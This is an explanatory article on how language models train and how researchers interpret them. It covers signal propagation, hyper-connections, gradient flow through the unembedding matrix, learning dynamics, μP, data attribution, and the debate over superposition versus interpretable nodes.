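Song and colleagues call *u* the document distinguishability. It is large when a document's tokens lie far from those of other documents relative to how much they differ among themselves. The document dimension, *d_C*, is the effective number of directions in which the tokens vary. If they vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in others, *d_C* is 50. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 2 rather than 3, because one direction dominates.

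At each layer, a document is one point on a chart of *u* against *d_C*, and these points form its path through the model. Song and colleagues traced these paths for 96 books, research papers and government reports. They used eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers, from five families including Qwen and Mistral. For comparison, they made 156 untrained runs by replacing the weights inside the layers with random numbers of various sizes while keeping the trained embeddings.

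Most untrained runs drifted towards one of two extremes. In 58 runs, mostly with small weights, *u* became large and *d_C* small, meaning that all the tokens in a document became much alike. Song and colleagues call this the collapse region and compare it to rank collapse. Another 90 runs, mostly with large weights, went to a noise region, where documents are hard to tell apart and tokens vary in many directions. The researchers link this outcome to entropy collapse. Only eight runs ended mainly in the area between the two, which the researchers call the working phase.

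All eight trained models entered the working phase, typically about a tenth of the way through their layers, and stayed there. They settled around *u* = 1.08 and *d_C* = 117. At these values, two tokens from the same document have an average similarity of about 0.09, after subtracting the average of the other documents. The models' final positions typically differed from the group average by a factor of 1.2. In groups of untrained runs with the same type and scale of random weights, the factor was between 1.9 and 24.

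A path can pass through the working phase without staying, so position alone does not distinguish trained from untrained models. Song and colleagues therefore modelled each movement on the chart, on logarithmic scales, as

next step = inertia × last step + pull at this position + random variation

In the untrained runs, the inertia was 0.29, so a path tended to keep moving in the same direction. Near the centre of the working phase, the pull brought paths closer together in one direction and moved them apart in another. In the trained models, the inertia was about zero, and the pull brought paths closer together in every direction.

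These effects are weak in any single layer. The gap between neighbouring paths grew by about 2.2 percent per layer in the untrained runs and shrank by about 1.1 percent per layer in the trained models. Over 40 layers at these rates, the gap would grow to 2.4 times its original size in an untrained model and shrink to 64 percent of it in a trained one. The trained rate is uncertain (0.5 to 3 percent), and random variation outweighed the pull at a typical layer. The gap still grew in untrained runs and shrank in trained models when the method of analysis changed or any one architecture was left out.

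No theory predicts where the boundary of the working phase should lie. Song and colleagues drew it around the positions where trained models outnumbered untrained runs, after weighting the two groups equally, so trained models were bound to fall mostly inside it. The more informative findings are that models from five families ended so close together and that their paths contracted.

To see when this behaviour appears, the team examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open model trained for 143,000 steps. At step 256, almost none of the positions in the second half of its layers were in the working phase. By step 512, the great majority were, and the inertia had dropped from roughly 0.5 to near zero. The contraction rate rose from about zero to positive over training, but without a comparable jump.

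Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition, like water freezing, and liken it to the abrupt appearance of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. There is no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change may have been gradual between them. Song's team followed only this model through training, and it finished at *u* = 0.63 and *d_C* = 27, some way from where the other eight settled. They also gave it shorter texts, which makes its final position hard to compare with the others'. At step 0, 89 percent of the positions were already in the working phase, but the paths were still drifting and only happened to be passing through it.

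### A wider stream, and a gain of 3,000

Signal size also affects the design of the largest models. Hyper-connections improve a transformer by replacing its single residual stream with several parallel ones, typically four, and mixing them at every layer using a small table of learned weights. In an experiment by DeepSeek, the full method cut the loss by 0.027, and most of that gain came from the mixing between streams.

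The mixing brings back the compounding problem, since a signal travelling along the streams now passes through one mixing table after another. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, calculated the largest factor by which the tables in a model with 27 billion weights could together amplify a signal, and it peaked at nearly 3,000. An average factor of only 1.14 per table would reach that level after 60 tables. At about step 12,000, the loss suddenly rose and the gradients became unstable.

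Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires every entry in the table to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. For example, if two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and the table keeps 70 percent of each and exchanges 30 percent, the new values are 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12, and neither value exceeds 10. Applying two such tables one after the other has the same effect as applying a single table of the same kind, so the limit holds at any depth.

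The program enforces the rule by making all entries positive and then rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. This satisfies the rule only approximately, but the largest amplification fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. Training took 6.7 percent longer, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual stream.

Despite its large amplification factor, the unconstrained model scored 48.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary model and 51.0 for the constrained one. The factor of 3,000 describes the worst case, and most signals may grow much less.

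DeepSeek later used the constrained version in a model with 61 layers and 1.6 trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the loss still spiked during training. The spikes coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not stop them from returning, but two other measures did. One limits both factors in each gated node to 10, so no activation can exceed 100. The other temporarily chooses the experts for each token using slightly older weights. DeepSeek's engineers found both by experiment and call the reason they work an open question.

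Part of the difficulty is that the exact formulas for variance and similarity assume independent random weights, which a model has only before its first update. Theories of very wide networks extend some of these calculations to learning itself. Kan and colleagues' bounds and Song and colleagues' measurements cover trained models, but they too describe sizes and averages, which don't measure what the signals mean. If someone applied the same random rotation to every vector in a trained model's residual stream halfway through the layers, all the sizes, similarities and values of *u* and *d_C* at that point would stay the same. But the weights of the later layers would no longer line up with the directions that carry information about the text, and the model would produce nonsense.

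## How does the error signal decide which weights change?

The error signal has a direction as well as a size, and both determine how each weight changes. Suppose a text begins "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "the" 0.1. If the next token is "Paris", the errors on the three scores are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The backward pass multiplies each token's row of the unembedding matrix by that token's error and adds the results:

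error on the final stream vector = 0.3 × row(Lyon) + 0.1 × row(the) − 0.4 × row(Paris)

Training adjusts the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which moves the stream vector toward the row for "Paris" and away from the other two rows.

Because every layer adds its output to the stream, this error reaches each layer directly. An early layer also receives error indirectly, through the later heads and nodes that use its output, and the backward pass adds up all these contributions.

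At a plain node, the calculation continues as in the one-node example, except that the error on the activation is now the dot product of the error vector with the node's output weights. If δ is the resulting error on the node's weighted sum, the gradient of an input weight is

average over all positions of (δ × incoming activation)

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the same rule for a whole layer as a sum over tokens. Here is an example for one weight and three positions:

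| Position in | Incoming activation | Returning error δ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| French news story | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| English novel | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two French texts push the weight in the same direction, but the English one cancels most of their effect. The average is −0.07, so gradient descent raises the weight slightly. A weight gets a large gradient only if its input and the error at its node vary together across many positions in a batch.

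Positions where the model is already right have little effect on the weights. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient from a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Other things being equal, a token given a probability of 0.99 sends back a fiftieth as much signal as one given 0.5.

### How much error gets past the output layer

The unembedding matrix in K2-Horizon 32B compresses the error during the backward pass from 250,624 entries, one for each token score, to 5,120. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that this compression slows training. They split the error on the scores into a part that gets through the matrix and a part that doesn't. In models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the blocked part had 95 to 99 percent of the magnitude of the whole error vector.

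The part of the error signal that gets through is at right angles to the part that is lost, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is still 14 to 31 percent as long as the whole signal. This agrees with the cosine similarities, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, that Godey and Artzi measured between the part that gets through and the whole.

To test the effect on learning, the researchers trained eight models with about 2 billion weights each on 11 billion tokens. The models were the same except that the output layer reduced the stream vector to a different number of values in each, from 32 to 4,096, before computing the scores. The model with 4,096 values needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with 32 reached after all 11 billion. The researchers also invented a language, SpamLang, in which every text repeats a single symbol. With 131,072 possible symbols, their model failed to learn the language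 at any learning rate they tried, although some setting of its weights would solve the task.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that a narrower output layer also limits the predictions a model can make. To separate the two effects, Murugan removed directions from the returning error without limiting the predictions. In a model with 2.26 million weights, halving the number of directions this way raised the loss by 0.059, compared with 0.180 for halving the output layer itself.

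The blocked error still trains the unembedding matrix. When Murugan removed it from that matrix's updates in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63. He also points out that 64 copies of one symbol amount to a single example. SpamLang therefore provided about five examples per symbol at its largest vocabulary size, not the 300 that Godey and Artzi counted.

Murugan's models are nearly 900 times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, so his numbers may not hold for larger models. His main point is still sound, because a vector of 5,120 numbers can move in only 5,120 independent directions, and the compressed error is the exact gradient for those directions. Neither Godey and Artzi nor Murugan found an alternative route for the error that reliably beat ordinary backpropagation.

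The unembedding matrix also changes throughout training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each prediction pulls the correct token's row towards the stream vector and pushes the other rows away. The same error can therefore shrink because the stream vector moves or because the rows do.

These changes can happen at different times. He and colleagues found that the matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600 in three Pythia models, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the final stream vector whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still no better than chance.

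He and colleagues also trained three small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. With a higher rate, the matrix developed earlier and the model's choices caught up sooner with the information in the stream, but the final losses differed by no more than 0.06. They trained each model only once.

### When examples pull against one another

Opposing gradients may help explain why training slows down. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights and plotted the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of steps. The curves were close to two straight lines, with a bend after about 5,000 steps. They call the bend loss deceleration. After it,

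loss at step T ≈ L × (t / T)ʳ

where *t* and *L* are the step and the loss at the bend, and *r* is the rate of improvement afterwards. Larger models bend at a lower loss and then improve faster:

| Model | Loss at the bend | r | Reduction in loss from ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3% |
| 472 million weights | 3.16 | 0.035 | 8% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 11% |

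Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to what they call zero-sum learning, in which progress on some tokens comes at the expense of others. They measure the conflict as

D = 1 − |sum of changes| / sum of |changes|

*D* is 0 if all the changes have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the three products in the French and English example, *D* is 1 − 0.2/1.4 = 0.86. Mircea and colleagues calculated *D* from the change in loss on each token between training steps *t* and 2*t*.

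During deceleration, *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of the changes that survived cancellation fell from 50 percent to 5 percent. The average size of the changes fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. Cancellation therefore accounts for most of the slowdown. Gradients on individual tokens also became more opposed during this period, although they conflicted a good deal from the start.

These measurements don't explain why the gradients become opposed. One plausible reason is that what a model learns early, such as how common each token is, helps with nearly every text, while what it learns later helps with only some. Larger models have more weights on which the tokens' gradients largely agree, and Mircea and colleagues suggest that this is why larger models improve faster after the bend.

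### A network whose learning can be solved exactly

Interactions between examples and weights usually make it impossible to calculate how learning will proceed. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found a case in which the parts can be calculated separately. Their network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them.

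They used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength *s*. In data about living things, for example, a strong component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the components, each component learns on its own. It has one weight *a* into the middle layer and one weight *b* out of it. Their product *u* = *ab* is what the network has learned so far, and learning is complete when *u* reaches *s*:

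da/dt = b(s − u)

db/dt = a(s − u)

These equations follow the same rule as before. The remaining error, *s* − *u*, returns through *b* to change *a*, so *a* barely moves while *b* is small, and the reverse is also true. If the two weights are equal, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the time until the component is half learned is

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

where *u*₀ is the starting value and the learning rate sets the unit of time. Starting from *u*₀ = 0.001, a component with *s* = 3 is half learned at *t* = 1.33 and one with *s* = 1 at *t* = 3.45.

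| Time | Learned, s = 3 | Learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

Each component stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, so the network's error falls in steps. A single-layer network doesn't behave this way. The weight *w* for a component of strength *s* follows d*w*/d*t* = *s* − *w*, so every component is half learned at *t* = 0.69, whatever its strength.

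The exact solution doesn't apply to networks with nonlinear nodes. A ReLU node passes some inputs and blocks others, so no single matrix describes what the network does, and training changes which inputs get through. The components then interact, and they may not form a fixed set. Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with S-shaped activation functions and found similar steps, but warned that the similarity probably depends on the task. *Neural networks* (2023) notes that some training choices that work well for deep linear networks also work for nonlinear ones. The linear case is better evidence of how steps can arise in language models than of when a particular skill will appear.

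### Lazy and rich learning

If *a* and *b* are not equal, the product follows

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

The factor *a*² + *b*² sets the speed of learning. For a component with strength *s* = 3 and small, equal starting weights, it grows from 0.002 to 6 during training. If *a* instead starts at 0 and *b* at 10, the network's output again starts close to zero, but the factor is already 100 and rises only to 100.2. Nearly all of the learning comes from *a* changing from 0 to 0.3. Components with strengths of 1 and 3 are both half learned at about *t* = 0.007, so the network doesn't learn them in separate steps.

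Researchers call learning lazy if the weights barely move from where they started, and rich if they change enough to produce new features. The quantity that separates the two in general is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = (gradient of the output for x) · (gradient of the output for x′)

Here the gradients are of the model's output, not its loss. The kernel measures how much a small training step on *x′* changes the output for *x*. In the two-weight example, it is *a*² + *b*².

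In a very wide network with the usual starting weights, the kernel hardly changes during training, because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. If 10,000 nodes feed an output and their activations are about 1, typical output weights are about 0.01. Changing each weight by 0.0001 in the right direction shifts the output by 1, even though that is only 1 percent of a typical weight. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed and mathematicians can solve the training exactly, even with nonlinear nodes. Simon and colleagues count kernel methods among the solvable settings on which they hope to build a theory.

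A fixed kernel determines which patterns the network learns quickly and how training on one example affects another. It cannot describe how nodes acquire new functions, because in this limit nodes keep the functions set by their random starting weights. If no node responds to French at the start, training cannot produce one that does. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel can change during training, so a calculation based on its starting value can miss the changes that make a trained model useful.

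### Reusing a learning rate at a larger size

Developers want large models to learn features too, but they can't afford to try many learning rates on them. The best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a wide one. Adam initially moves every weight by about the learning rate, η, whatever the size of its gradient. At a node that reads *n* numbers, these changes tend to line up with the inputs, so the node's sum changes by about

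n × η × typical input

If a developer tunes η on a model of width 256 and reuses it at width 5,120, the sums change 20 times as much per step.

Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, corrects for this by making the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to the width. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.0005 at width 5,120. The embeddings keep the same rate, because looking up a token doesn't involve a sum over the width.

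Under μP, the unembedding weights also start at about 1/*n* instead of the usual 1/√*n*. With the usual size, a change of fixed size in every stream entry could shift a token's score by about √*n*. Wider models would then need smaller changes in their hidden layers, which would push them towards lazy learning. With weights of about 1/*n*, the shift stays the same size at any width. The method is called "maximal update" because it aims to let every layer learn as much as possible without activations or scores exploding as the width grows.

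Developers can therefore search for good settings on a narrow model and use them on a wide one. The argument covers only width, so developers need separate rules or new experiments when they change depth, batch size or training length.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits which solutions training can settle into. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½*hx*², where *x* is the distance from the minimum and *h* is the curvature, or sharpness. The gradient is *hx*, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by

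1 − ηh

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. With a sharpness of 25, the factor is −1.5 and each overshoot is larger than the last. The overshoots grow whenever the sharpness *h* is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

When researchers train networks by plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. The loss keeps falling, but unevenly. This behavior is called the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

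The two-weight example shows how the learning rate can determine which solution training reaches. For *s* = 3, both starting points lead to *ab* = 3, so the finished networks compute the same output. But at a solution the sharpness is also *a*² + *b*², which is 6 for the equal weights and about 100 for the unequal ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle at the equal weights but not at the unequal ones, where any small deviation would grow until the weights either moved to a flatter solution or diverged.

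The simple limit of 2/η doesn't apply directly to language models because their developers use small random batches, Adam and a changing learning rate. Mircea and colleagues measured sharpness along the direction of each update and found that it peaked before deceleration and then fell. They conclude that overshooting sharp minima is unlikely to explain why progress on different tokens begins to cancel out.

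### Tracing a behaviour back to training texts

If two gradients show how training on one text affects another, they should also help to identify the texts behind a particular output. This task is called data attribution. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how the model's loss on an output *q* would change if developers removed a text *z* and trained again:

influence of z on q = (gradient for q) · H⁻¹(gradient for z)

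*H* is the Hessian, a table of the loss's curvatures. Weights can move further in flat directions than in steep ones, and multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to invert, so practical methods use approximations.

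Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these methods on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence their filters could find that had a certain property, then retrained the model to confirm that it no longer learned the property. They then checked how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential came from the removed set. For the grammar of sentences such as "There are few cars", the best method reached 86 percent. For reflexives such as "himself", it reached only 30 percent, while simple word matching reached 100 percent. For facts, no method exceeded 35 percent.

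Many of the apparent mistakes were related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the influential sentences often mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Part of the problem is that models also learn facts from sentences that don't state them. Removing the sentences that stated a fact, along with many that mentioned just one of its names, lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by less than 4 percentage points.

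It is harder to find the documents that taught a model a fact when many documents repeat that fact. Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. A method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10 percent when there were 50.

Part of the reason is the factor 1 − *p*, which shrinks the gradient from a token almost to zero when the finished model predicts that token confidently, even if the token states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across several methods and datasets, this raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

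Differentiating through the whole training run is more accurate. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give every training example a weight, normally 1, and calculate how a small change in each of these weights would affect the final output. They tested the method by removing a random 1 percent of the examples and training again. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

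The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and analysing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by analysing weighted mixtures of outputs and estimating the individual results from them. Their largest language model had 92 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

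The effect of removing a text also depends on what else stays the same. MAGIC keeps the starting weights and the order of the data, so it estimates the effect on one particular model. Other methods estimate the average effect if developers shuffled the data and trained again. According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers often confuse the two. They can differ because texts used late in training have more influence on the model.

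Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that an example can greatly change how much the outputs vary between training runs without necessarily changing their average, so the average alone can miss its effect. Measuring such effects directly takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 training examples that required 2,550 models. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each left out one example.

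Another choice is how many texts to remove at once. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one may change almost nothing, while removing all 50 may erase the fact from the model. A method that scores each document by the effect of removing it alone could then correctly give all 50 low scores, even though together they taught the model the fact.

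## What does a single node do in a trained model?

A node's role consists of what makes it active and what it then adds to the residual stream. The weights determine both, but people can't tell what a node does by reading its 5,120 input weights. Researchers therefore run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the node is most active, and look for what those passages have in common.

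A single node often responds to inputs with no obvious common theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a node in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A node in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such nodes polysemantic. Many brain cells also respond to a mixture of things.

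A node with unrelated inputs can still have a consistent output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a node in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" for two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates this node does not mention John.

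A gated node needs two descriptions, because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. When the gate sum *g* is large and positive, the activation is roughly *g* times the other sum, *u*:

a ≈ g × u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

A node's activation is most positive when the stream vector lines up with the sum of the node's two lists of input weights, and most negative when it lines up with their difference. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the node's positive and negative sides can have unrelated triggers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each node as two features. Other researchers call the two sides poles.

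### More features than dimensions

The best-known explanation for polysemantic nodes is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do this. Their network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter vector *h*, then tries to recover the list:

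h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* points along each direction. The term *b* is a list of learned constants.

Suppose there are three features, but *h* has only two entries. The network can use three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. With *b* at zero, the network recovers the following:

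| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature comes back perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference. Two come back at half strength, and three cancel out.

The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active. If each is active with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that stores two features at right angles and ignores the third has an error of *p*. Superposition's error is 66 times smaller than this when *p* is 1 percent, but slightly larger when *p* is 50 percent.

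Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active, and more when the features were rarely active. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. If the two entries of *h* were nodes, superposition would make the first polysemantic, because it would respond to all three features in the example above.

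Large models have room for many more features. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.014. If *k* features are active at once, their interference with any other feature is about √(k/5,120), or 0.1 for 50 active features. A moderately negative *b* would filter out most of this interference, even if the model stored many times more than 5,120 features. But Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their results extend to real networks.

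Nodes can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one node that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the node is on only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the node is on in the first two situations, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic node because its loss is lower, even though a single node cannot hold the overlapping directions that superposition requires.

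*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists causes of polysemanticity other than superposition, such as features at right angles to each other that do not line up with the nodes. If two features had the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both nodes would respond to both features. A polysemantic node is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

### Recovering features with a second network

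If the features are overlapping directions, someone who wants to read them has to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It rewrites a list of node activations *x* as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x ≈ b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The *d*s are the dictionary's directions, and the *f*s are the activations of its features. The last term penalises the total activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

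The penalty helps select among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose the model's true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A dictionary with those two entries represents (1, 0) with a total activation of 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs 0.71 of each entry, a total of 1.41, so the penalty favours the true features. However, if both features are always active together, the vector is (1, 1). The true dictionary then needs a total of 2 and the rotated one only 1.41, so the penalty favours the rotated dictionary. The method therefore depends on features being rare, as superposition does.

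Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a one-layer model with 512 nodes, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features closely and found its typical feature easier to interpret than a node. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, so it is unclear which size is right. The sparsity penalty can also cause absorption, in which a general feature stops activating wherever a more specific one can take its place. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature.

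Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a model's residual stream made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers who trace a circuit have to insert autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

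Two training runs can produce different dictionaries for the same model. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeatedly trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, but they learn to compute a layer's output from its input. Roughly 30 percent of features had a close match in another run when the dictionary had about 32,000 features, but only about 2 percent did when it had a million.

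A more basic concern is that a plausible feature may not reflect anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders can yield convincing explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics made a dead salmon appear to respond to social scenes. Explanations of nodes need the same caution, because people and AI systems can find a theme in almost any short list of texts.

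### Early attempts to describe nodes

Autoencoders became popular partly because direct descriptions of nodes had worked badly. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 passages marked with a node's activations and asked it for a short description of the node. A model then used only this description to predict the node's activations on text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

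The team described all 307,200 nodes of a GPT-2 model in this way. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) independently tested whether nodes were active on all the texts that fitted their descriptions and on no others. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates.

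Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalled in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7 percent of the nodes were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata also cited the ratings that Bricken and colleagues published for their small model. The median node scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

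Direct readings had other weaknesses. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) notes that researchers listed nodes without stating a threshold for inclusion, and that findings did not carry over from one study to the next. But researchers who read nodes directly don't have to train anything, and they can remove a node to test what it does and repeat the reading at another checkpoint.

### Goodfire's case for nodes

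Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable nodes. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the nodes in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader nodes rather than nodes that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one node for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

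A single circuit had also been influential. In 2019, Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog nodes. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those nodes for later nodes to recover. Cammarata now says that no later node uses that combination of dog nodes, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

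This is a serious challenge to the original examples, especially because it comes from someone who helped find them. It doesn't affect the demonstration that small networks can use superposition. We still don't know how much large language models use it, and results from an image classifier can't settle that.

For language models, Cammarata offers a different explanation of apparently unrelated responses, which he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a node starts with a narrow role and gains others during training, each developing from an earlier one. One node first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, but the first and last might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished node.

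Training could lead a node that responds to "diy" to respond to "do it yourself" as well. Once the node is active on "diy", its output may help to predict words about tools or home repairs. Similar words are likely to follow "do it yourself", so if the node is even slightly active on that phrase, gradient descent can adjust the weights to make it respond more strongly. This mechanism is plausible, but the example alone doesn't establish it.

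If superposition is the right explanation, a network packs features together only because they rarely occur at the same time, and the order in which a node acquires them should look arbitrary. If recursive generalization is right, a node's roles grow from one another, and the links should be visible in intermediate checkpoints. Cammarata writes that this second pattern holds in every case he has followed, but his summary of the argument does not give a failure rate from a random sample of nodes.

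His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, covers both poles of its nodes. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, followed the essay with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is the model that lost little when they silenced 92.2 percent of its expert activations. For each node, they traced which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes, each a distinct computational role. Most nodes had a single mode, or one mode with far more effect than the rest.

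AI agents then ran experiments on the nodes and wrote descriptions of them. The team checked these descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A model used the description to tell passages that activate the node from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed the node and substituted activations predicted from its description. At strong activations, this recovered 73 percent of the damage that they considered restorable.
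- **Writing new text:** A model wrote passages that activated nodes more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last of these is hard to achieve with a description that merely sounds right. Achieving it shows that the description includes something that drives the node, although it may omit other things that do.

### What counts as one job

The 90 percent figure depends on how people group a node's responses and how weak a response they include, as Cammarata acknowledges in a note. For example, one node responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which an auditor could call one job or several. Cammarata regards the overall score as a rough guide and cares more about why a node's responses belong together.

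Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the top and bottom 3 percent of a node's activations, where they find most of its influence on later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in separate tests. They found that nodes were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable when sampled across the whole range, where their responses formed several distinct clusters. Part of the dispute is therefore about which activations matter, since a node could have one important function and still respond weakly to many unrelated things.

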